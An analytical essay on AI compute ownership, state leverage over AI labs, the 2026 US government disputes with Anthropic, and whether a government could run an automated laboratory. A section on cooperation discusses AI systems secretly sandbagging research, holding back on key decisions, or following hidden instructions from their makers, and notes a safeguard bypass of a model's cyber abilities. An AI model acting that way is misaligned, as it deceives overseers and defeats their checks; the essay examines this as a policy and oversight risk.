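Governments own a small part of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI found that the private sector's share of computing power in AI clusters (groups of chips that work as one machine) rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The computing power of public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while that of private clusters grew by a factor of 2.7. If both rates had continued for another year, the public share would have fallen to about 14 percent. These figures are rough because the data covered, by Epoch AI's estimate, only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance in March 2025. Epoch AI no longer maintains the dataset.

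The largest known public machine for AI in May 2025 was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, it had less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI. The government uses El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, so it could not switch the machine to AI research without cutting back on those simulations.

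Analysts compare AI hardware in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus at about 300,000, which implies fewer than 75,000 for El Capitan. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, more than 20 times El Capitan's total. If a frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, a machine the size of El Capitan could run tens of thousands. A government that obtained the right model weights would then have plenty of research labour but few chips for experiments, and if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute were 0.5, that labour would be almost useless.

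The government also could not expect better research methods to make up for having less compute than the leading developers. Epoch AI concluded that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not keep up by inventing better methods or learning from the leaders. The leaders can also run more automated researchers, which may widen the gap as more research is automated.

Private AI developers often use chips that other companies own. The table lists Epoch AI's central estimates of each developer's chip use at the end of 2025, alongside the companies that supplied most of the hardware.

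| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceXAI |

The ranking is uncertain because DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. It is much clearer who owns their compute and who rents it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent laboratories, own very little of what they use. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of the original Colossus and part of its successor from a competitor. It also reportedly plans to buy a large number of Google's chips, which would make it less dependent on the companies it rents from.

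Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, or about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google's own laboratory used roughly a third of the company's share, and the rest served cloud customers and products such as search and advertising. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's total, less than any one of the leading American cloud companies.

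"Owning" is a loose term here. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that rents them out, but data centre developers or outside investors partly own some of the hardware it assigns to technology companies, and some of that hardware is collateral for loans. A government that seized a data centre might therefore have to deal with lenders and investors as well as the technology company.

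### What a state controls without owning chips

A state has power over compute because data centres are large, fixed buildings. By Epoch AI's count, about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance was in the United States in May 2025, and 15 percent was in China. American officials can therefore reach most frontier compute under American law. Data centres would also be difficult to hide, as outside researchers already study them with satellite images.

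The hardware is also geographically concentrated. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held the equivalent of around 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly two-fifths of Epoch AI's central estimate of all the compute Anthropic used. A court order, power cut or police cordon at one campus could therefore deprive a lab of much of its compute.

#### Land and electricity

The capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to supply about 1.5 million average American homes. The company expects to reach at least ten gigawatts in 2027. Nobody can draw that much power without either the cooperation of utilities and regulators or permits for very large generators.

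Control over new connections is powerful because compute grows so quickly. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. If a government had blocked all of the company's new capacity that year but left its existing chips alone, OpenAI would have ended the year with about a quarter of the compute it actually had.

But this power is hard to use against a single laboratory. If officials delay a data centre meant for Anthropic, a cloud company may be able to offer it space in another one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which left a great deal of hardware they could try to outbid others for.

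Laboratories may come to have less room to grow by renting existing chips. Epoch AI gives the example of two laboratories that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their use every year while the world's stock triples. They would use about 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Laboratories that had already rented most of the available chips would need new buildings to keep growing, so being refused a permit would harm them much more than it does today.

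The federal government also does not control most of these decisions. Local officials usually decide what developers can build, and state regulators have considerable authority over electricity. A president who wants to punish a laboratory cannot rely on a county in Indiana to deny a permit to the laboratory's landlord, particularly if the county wants the tax revenue. Federal agencies can more easily help a project, for example by offering federal land or speeding up environmental reviews, than obstruct it.

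#### Exports and imports

The federal government has firmer control over the chip trade. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Epoch AI reports that Chinese companies' share of the world's compute has fallen over time. Official Nvidia exports to China paused in 2025 after Washington tightened the rules on one of the company's chips, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power.

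Some restricted chips reach China despite export controls. Epoch AI cites one estimate that smugglers brought in more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 2024. Chinese companies can also rent compute abroad, which the ownership figures leave out. But closing the gap with the American cloud companies would take millions of chips, probably more than anyone could smuggle. The controls have made hardware much scarcer for Chinese developers than for American ones, but they have not stopped Chinese AI development.

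The same rules give Washington some power over American companies. A company that cannot get a permit to build at home may consider building abroad, but it could then need an export licence for the chips. The government can also tax or delay chip imports, which include many of the most advanced chips because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Doing so would hurt every American laboratory, so it is a poor way to put pressure on one of them, especially for an administration that fears falling behind China.

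These powers let a government slow a laboratory down, or stop it by cutting off its electricity, but not run it. The government can also block a product without touching hardware, as it did when it restricted access to an Anthropic model in June 2026. A credible threat to halt research is still useful in bargaining, but if the government needs the laboratory's next model, carrying out the threat would disrupt its own supply.

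### Why cloud companies might gain first

If automation makes chips more important than researchers, the obvious beneficiaries are the companies that own the chips. Epoch AI found that the five largest own most of the world's AI compute. They also have the buildings, electricity connections and engineers needed to run it. A state would have to pass a law, sign a contract or send in officials to get anything comparable.

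Under the sharing rule from the earlier bargaining examples, a cloud company gets more when a laboratory has few other sources of chips. Suppose an automated laboratory and its cloud company can make 100 together, and the cloud company could make 40 by renting the chips to somebody else. If the laboratory could find few other chips and make only 10 with them, cooperation adds 50, which they split equally, so the cloud company gets 65 and the laboratory 35. If the laboratory could make 50 with chips from other suppliers, cooperation adds only 10, so the cloud company gets 45 and the laboratory 55.

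Chips were scarce in the first months of 2026, when hourly rental prices rose by about 30 percent. But the large laboratories rent from several suppliers. OpenAI, which already used Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, added Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic rents from at least four companies. No single supplier can shut either laboratory down, although losing one at short notice would hurt.

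Long contracts also protect the laboratories for a while. If the contract fixes the price, Amazon cannot charge Anthropic more because Anthropic's research has become more valuable. But Amazon keeps control over whatever the contract leaves open. A contract written for a company with thousands of researchers may leave a lot open when the customer becomes an automated research operation. Any expansion, or an urgent request to move chips from one use to another, would give Amazon a chance to ask for better terms.

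A cloud company without the weights of an automated researcher can only rent its chips to others. If just one laboratory had such a system, several chip owners would compete to host it, and the laboratory could keep most of the gain. If three or four laboratories had equally good systems and chips remained scarce, chip owners would keep more of the gain. Automation could therefore shift income from researchers first to the leading laboratory's shareholders, and later to cloud companies as rival laboratories catch up.

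The objection is probably right about who would earn the money, but it is less convincing about who would prevail in a conflict with the state. Cloud companies have fixed assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States, and they depend on permits, trade rules and courts to use and protect them. A hostile government could also damage their large businesses outside frontier AI, such as online shopping or office software. An official who wanted to pressure a laboratory might find it easier to start with the company that owns its chips.

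The state also depends on cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, because government departments run many of their systems on those companies' clouds. A threat to disrupt either company would alarm officials who rely on its services. These companies also employ people in many congressional districts, lobby heavily, and can afford years of litigation. The state would still face a difficult counterparty, because a cloud company is much larger than a laboratory, even though it cannot leave as a laboratory's researchers can.

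Google is the hardest case for the thesis that automating research would erode AI developers' power. It designs its own AI chips, owns more compute than anyone else, and has its own frontier lab, DeepMind. If automation made DeepMind's researchers unnecessary, their leverage would pass to Google's executives, who already control the chips and the weights. The executives could move hardware from cloud customers or advertising to research without another company's permission, and a government would have no separate supplier to pressure.

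## Whether a government could take over an automated laboratory and run it

A government that controls a laboratory's chips, electricity and buildings can stop its research, but that control isn't enough to keep the research going while it depends on people who can leave. On 13 June 2026 Andrew Curran, an online commentator on AI, replied to the economist Tyler Cowen that the US government could run the laboratories without their present staff once automated researchers are as good as human ones. A 2026 essay on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in AI safety publish, similarly argues that a more automated firm may be easier to seize because fewer of its employees are critical to its output.

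### The takeover argument

Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. A laboratory can resist a government today mainly because its staff do work that nobody else can do, and can stop doing it.
2. AI systems will come to do all of that work, including choosing experiments and judging the results.
3. Those systems will work as well for the government as for the company that trained them.
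4. The government can take control of the weights, code, data and hardware while they still work.
5. Officials, or people they hire, can tell whether the research is going well.
6. The laboratory stays close enough to the frontier, despite rivals, lawsuits and resignations, to be worth having.

Curran's parity would establish only the second premise. A government could have automated researchers as good as the best human ones and still fail to run the laboratory if those researchers refused to work for it, or if none of its staff could tell good results from bad ones. Any takeover would also need a legal basis in an existing emergency law or a new act of Congress.

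Commentators disagree about whether a government should have the power to take over an AI laboratory. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sees such proposals as the latest of the calls for political control that follow every major technological revolution. Whoever is right, a government that took over a laboratory would still have to run it.

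The US government used its powers against Anthropic twice in 2026. It did not try to run the company either time, but the two cases show how much the government can do with those powers and where it needs the company's cooperation.

### The export control directive

Anthropic built its Fable 5 model on a more powerful system, Mythos, and added safeguards to keep users from accessing Mythos's cyber abilities. Researchers at Amazon found a way around these safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it saw no other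 way to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that other developers might now need a way to check their users' nationality.

Anthropic objected that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that other companies' models could find the same flaws without any trick. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should be done through a transparent process set out in law.

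The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government had lifted the export controls by 1 July. Anthropic then brought Fable 5 back gradually. The government at first cleared Mythos 5 only for US organisations, while Anthropic worked with officials to extend access to its other partners.

The episode showed that the government has considerable power to stop a developer from offering a model. Within hours of receiving one letter, Anthropic withdrew a model that, by its own account, had reached hundreds of millions of people. The government needed Anthropic to comply, but a company that refuses an export control order risks heavy penalties. Researchers who disagreed with the order had little leverage, because switching off a model takes no rare skill. The directive did not specify what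 Anthropic should build or how its models should behave, so it is not evidence that the government can direct a developer's work.

If the government had been trying to run the laboratory, the order would have hindered it. Anthropic's staff already relied on Claude to write most of their code, and the order barred foreign employees from the newest models, though they could still use older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8. Hart and Moore trace this kind of indirect power over people to control of an asset. As AI does more of the research, a government could sideline particular researchers by cutting off their access to the model, without needing their employer to dismiss them.

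According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the directive would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. The government lifted the controls too soon to show whether he was right. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the directive "cartoonish" but speculated that Anthropic's more safety-minded employees might welcome anything that slowed AI development.

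### The Pentagon dispute

The Department of War had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out some uses. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to remove all these restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible.

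On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone who worked with the department, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was essential to national security.

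Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, cancelled its contracts and began removing Claude from department systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department also wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

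Because the department had relied on two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results.

| Date (2026) | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Rules for Anthropic at an early stage |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit appeals court | Refuses to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | District court, California | Finds the first designation unlawful |
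| 25 September | D.C. Circuit appeals court | Upholds the second designation, by 2 to 1 |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. The appeals court saw the case differently from the start. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. The same three judges, named in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), later split on the final ruling. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to ETV Bharat's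 *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The second designation remains in force despite the California ruling (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings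 in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The department tried to direct Anthropic and failed. Nine months after the deadline, Anthropic had not given up its two restrictions, and Hegseth had not carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The department did stop its own and its contractors' use of Claude in defence work. That hurt Anthropic's business, but it didn't stop the company from training new models or selling shares to the public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

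On 20 November Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, still called the company "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two in Lin's account, so Michael was either describing Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms or exaggerating.

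Running the existing model depended less on staff cooperation than one might expect. Lin found that the restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, could not see how the department used Claude, and had no hidden access to it. If the department had ignored the contract, the model would have kept running. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

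The department needed Anthropic's people for the next model. Within months of the break, officials were discussing Mythos with the company they had blacklisted. Katsas' reasoning also rests on Anthropic's control over future versions. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained Claude and could in theory send updates. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. A government that accepts this has a reason to want its own laboratory, and automation might make one possible.

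### The same takeover at three levels of automation

Suppose 1,000 people do a laboratory's research before any automation. The company then uses AI to do the same amount of research with fewer people. A task counts as automated only if AI does it with no human involved, and every project includes some of each kind of task. The government then takes over the laboratory, most of the staff leave, and the government keeps or recruits 100 suitable people.

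| Research done by AI | People needed for full speed | Speed if 100 stay | Speed if nobody stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 80% | 200 | 50% | 0% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

At 20 percent, the laboratory needs 800 people and the government has 100, so the government gets an eighth of the research it hoped for. It would do better to leave the company alone and buy its models, even on terms the government disliked. The companies had not reached even the first row by this strict standard in August 2026, since Anthropic found no area of its research in which AI worked entirely without people.

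If AI does 80 percent of the research and the government has 100 recruits to replace the remaining 200 staff, the research runs at half speed. That estimate is probably too high, because the last 200 people would be the ones whose judgement is hardest to replace. Perhaps only 20 of the recruits could do the work, which would reduce the speed to 10 percent. Officials would also be most likely to misjudge the situation at this stage. Seeing AI do four-fifths of the research, they could easily conclude that the staff no longer mattered, and discover the mistake only after the staff had gone.

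Fully automated research would continue at full speed even if every researcher resigned. A government that took over the laboratory would still need people to repair machines, guard the model weights, pay suppliers and deal with customers, but many organisations employ such people, including the cloud companies that own most of the hardware.

Curran's claim is therefore plausible for a fully automated laboratory but wrong for one that is far from fully automated. The table also assumes that the AI systems do what the government asks.

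### Whether the AI systems would cooperate

An automated researcher might refuse to work for a government because of how its makers trained it, even if they didn't intend it to, whereas human researchers might refuse because they object to the government's orders. There is little evidence on this, because nobody has taken over a laboratory whose AI systems did the research.

In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic had not intended this and worked with the agency to fix it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the appeals court counted refusals against Anthropic even though the company had later resolved them. The CDC incident was minor, but a government that had driven out Anthropic's staff would have to fix such problems itself or ask the AI systems to fix them.

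The AI systems might refuse to run the laboratory for the government. If their makers had trained them not to help with mass surveillance, they might also refuse to train a successor that would. The government could then use an older model, a rival's model or its own engineers to retrain them. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, notes that safety advocates have long worried that people can customise downloadable models until few safeguards remain. A government with the weights of a frontier model could do the same. Open refusal would therefore probably delay a takeover rather than defeat it, although retraining might damage the abilities that made the system worth seizing.

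Hidden disobedience would be harder to deal with. A company that expected a takeover could train its systems to do mediocre research for anyone else, or to follow a secret instruction from the company. Most experiments fail anyway, so a run of poor results would be weak evidence of sabotage. Officials could test the systems on problems already solved by other means, or have a rival's model check their work. These checks would catch a system that did badly at everything, but perhaps not one that held back only on the most important decisions.

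There is no evidence that any American laboratory has done this. Lin found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". But a government that had taken a laboratory from unwilling owners could hardly rely on their goodwill, and it might have to check the systems before using them. The owners might also remove safeguards against misuse that the government wanted to keep, or delete the weights before officials arrived. Deleting the weights would make the fourth premise false without any special training of the model.

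A system that obeyed whoever operated it would cause none of these problems for the government, but it would also obey a thief or a rogue executive. How easily a state can take over an automated laboratory therefore depends partly on how the company has already trained the system.

### Whether officials could judge the work

A government with obedient systems would still have to know what to ask of them and whether the results were good. The US government's record with Anthropic is not encouraging. The Pentagon's four-page memorandum justifying the first designation relied on the claim that Anthropic kept hidden access to Claude once it was inside a national security system. The government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings people cannot inspect. By then it had been using Claude for about two years. However,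 Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic, so the mistake may reflect their motives more than their technical ability.

The government employs experts in software vulnerabilities, notably at the National Security Agency, but judging frontier research is a different skill. Officials could easily compare a new model's test scores with the old one's. They would find it much harder to decide whether a three-month training run was worth its share of the chips, or whether an AI system that recommended the run had considered the alternatives honestly. If they approved every recommendation because they couldn't evaluate any of them, the AI systems would be running the laboratory even though the government owned it.

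Outside experts could help a government run a laboratory it had taken over. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei asked Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators embedded in laboratories. Ya Libnan adds that he suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one, and legal authority for the government to block training or releases. He was asking for the power to stop a laboratory's work, not to run it. But evaluators who spent a year inside a laboratory would learn how its research worked, and the government would want to hire them if it took over.

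### Rivals, judges and resignations

A seized laboratory would also have to keep up with its rivals. If it ran at half speed, as in the second row of the table, it would make six months' progress in a year, while rivals moving at the old speed would make twelve. That six-month lag would be serious, since jhallard estimates that a copied model falls behind the best commercial ones within a quarter. Seizing every American laboratory would remove the domestic rivals, but the government would then need far more people to stay. It would also lose the alternative vendors that strengthen its position now, such as when Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from".

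Foreign rivals would continue their research during a takeover. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that China's government is stealing model weights from American companies and has more access to frontier models than the US government does. If he is right, a takeover might protect the weights better, but it would also slow down a laboratory whose rivals already had its latest work. This objection is weaker if the laboratory is fully automated, because its research need not slow down at all. The competition would then depend largely on who had more chips and better models.

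Courts could intervene, but the Pentagon dispute suggests that their timing would matter as much as their decision. Lin first ruled for Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. The appeals court took 200 days to reach a final ruling and left the designation in force throughout. Judges might act faster on a takeover, because it would do much more harm than a designation. If they did not, a fully automated laboratory could train more than one new model in 200 days, and the government could copy the weights in much less time. A judge could order the government to return the buildings and the shares, but could not easily undo the government's gain in knowledge.

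Researchers would probably resist a takeover more strongly than a halt. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Ya Libnan reports that by late November many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this and said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks. People with these worries might welcome a government order to stop but refuse to continue the same research under military direction. This fits past revolts and letters, in which laboratory staff objected to particular people in charge or particular uses of their work more often than to the state.

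A government could therefore count on some help from the staff if it closed a laboratory, but on much less if it tried to run one, even though running it would take more help. Before full automation, a few employees with the right passwords could do a great deal of damage as they left, although they would risk prison.

### Losing the people who could refuse

The takeover argument treats staff who can refuse as an obstacle, but they are also a safeguard. A president who wanted an AI system for spying on political opponents, or a chief executive who wanted one that secretly favoured the company, would today need help from many people, any of whom could object, work slowly, resign or call a journalist. *Extreme power concentration* describes the automation of labour as the main driver of concentrated power, because it removes the need for humans to do the work. *New 80k problem profile*, which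 introduces an overview of the subject by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also warns that small groups could command large AI workforces.

The number of people who know about an abuse can greatly affect whether anyone reports it. Suppose each person has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. With 15 people, it is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26 percent. Real people influence one another, and a leader can choose the last 15 for their loyalty, so the true chance for the small group could be even lower.

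An automated laboratory would lack the staff who could have refused orders, whether a company or the state ran it. If the state took it over, a few officials would make the same few decisions. A government does answer to courts, a legislature and elections, but secrecy could keep judges, legislators and voters from learning what the laboratory was doing. Citizens depend more on these outside checks when the state needs fewer people.

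The LessWrong essay suggests a partial answer, using some of the new AI labour for scrutiny. Automated auditors could read every instruction and every change to a model, which no human team has time to do. They would not fear for their jobs, and a laboratory with millions of automated researchers could easily spare a few thousand. The auditors might notice an attempt to insert a hidden loyalty that a dozen tired engineers would miss.

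But whoever runs the laboratory could also retrain the AI auditors, switch them off or decide who reads their reports. Unlike a human employee, who can tell outsiders what she knows after she leaves work, an AI auditor needs a way to contact them that the laboratory's operator cannot close. The auditors would therefore have to run on computers belonging to someone else, such as a court or an independent inspector, with direct access to the laboratory's records. It would also help if another company had trained them, since copies of one model could share the same blind spot or hidden loyalty.

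Congress might provide part of this. Wiblin sees signs of large majorities for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and for requiring the companies to report incidents to Congress. Whistleblower protection becomes less useful as automation replaces the employees who might come forward, but a reporting duty could still work under full automation if inspectors could check the reports.

Developers could also train their systems to refuse abusive orders from anyone, including the developer. That would replace some of the resistance that staff now provide and make a takeover for abusive purposes harder. But a company that did this might lose its government business. ETV Bharat reports that the appeals court's majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Unless the full court changes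 that ruling, a laboratory that builds refusals into its models risks exclusion from defence work, and a competitor whose models obey every lawful order can take its place.

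## How early automation could deepen a laboratory's lead over the state

A government that waits until a laboratory no longer needs its researchers also gives the laboratory time to use automation to its own advantage. According to the head-start thesis, the laboratory will gain more from the wait than the government will. Meanwhile, officials may see less of the research and rely more on its results.

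### Why the developer benefits first

A developer can use a new model for research before it is finished, while customers have to wait for safety tests and a launch. Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, describe a "winner takes all" dynamic. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers, so it gains most by automating their work. The developer with the best system can automate the most, and so pulls further ahead. Stix and colleagues think that as this advantage grows, developers may offer outsiders fewer of their best systems and keep some for internal use only.

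Every experiment an agent runs also adds to the developer's data on its own workflows, which Chan and colleagues already call unmatched. The company that automates first therefore has the most data for training better agents.

Money can also widen the lead. A better model earns more, and the developer can spend the income on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues say such effects are "self-evidently already occurring" at individual firms. But the need for income makes it harder to keep a model secret, because customers only pay for models they can use. Anthropic could not easily keep its best models from customers for long, because its compute commitments are very large.

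### Whether progress feeds on itself

How far the lead grows depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, written *r*. It is the number of times the quality of AI software doubles each time research labour doubles.

In a fully automated laboratory, better software provides more research labour, because the same chips can run more automated researchers, or better ones. If software twice as good does the work of twice as many researchers, progress depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of labour. Progress continues at the same pace if *r* is 1 and accelerates if *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, improvements become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades.

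Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality *A* as:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Under full automation, *E* is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is above 1.

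Ho and Whitfill used historical data on three subfields of AI research to estimate *r*, and their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, which gives an *r* of about 1.39. At that value, each doubling of software quality makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the present rate. On that assumption, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at the original pace would take about five weeks.

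The table compares this case with two lower values of *r*, keeping the same β and the same first doubling.

| *r* | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for all five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 9.1 months | 33 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 22.5 months |
| 1.39 | 1.5 months | 14 months |

Ho and Whitfill's data do not rule out the case in the first row. Their 90 percent ranges for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1.

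The 17-month figure also assumes that AI already does all the research, *r* stays constant, neither compute nor data runs short, and a more capable system is worth proportionally more researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the true *r* could be lower or higher than the estimates. Ho and Whitfill's data come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress they attribute to research may have required the extra chips. If so, *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, and including them would raise *r*. Economists have tested this kind of formula only on growth of a few percent a year. The calculation shows what an *r* of 1.39 would imply, but it is a poor basis for a forecast.

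### How strong the feedback is now

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues look at today's partial automation, and their rough estimate is that it is not yet enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At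 15 percent per point, the staff would have become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

The threshold is also uncertain, because it is based on returns to research of exactly 1. That value was used because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. With returns of 1.39, the threshold would fall to about 11 percent, which is still above 9 percent. This comparison is approximate, because Cunningham and colleagues include compute in research effort and Chan and colleagues do not.

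The feedback is probably getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

Outside tests had not shown a speed-up by August 2026. IFP reports that Epoch AI's data showed none, although Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a higher trend. If progress does accelerate, Cunningham and colleagues expect it to do so first in work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. A company could then be far ahead in software without any special advantage in politics or business strategy.

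### How a three-month lead becomes fifteen

A developer's lead can grow a great deal without an intelligence explosion. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its rivals, and automation triples its pace for six months while theirs stays the same. The developer makes 18 months' worth of progress while the rivals make six, so its lead grows from three months to 15 (3 + 18 − 6).

In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely a similar speed-up was, in which growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The median expert put the chance at 20 percent and the median superforecaster at 8 percent, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Both groups answered before most of the recent automation.

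The 15 months measure progress at the old pace. If the rivals also reached triple pace, they could cover the same distance in five months, though the leader would have advanced further by then. The lead keeps growing only while the rivals are slower, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reported rapid automation in 2026. A government that isn't building frontier models can't catch up this way.

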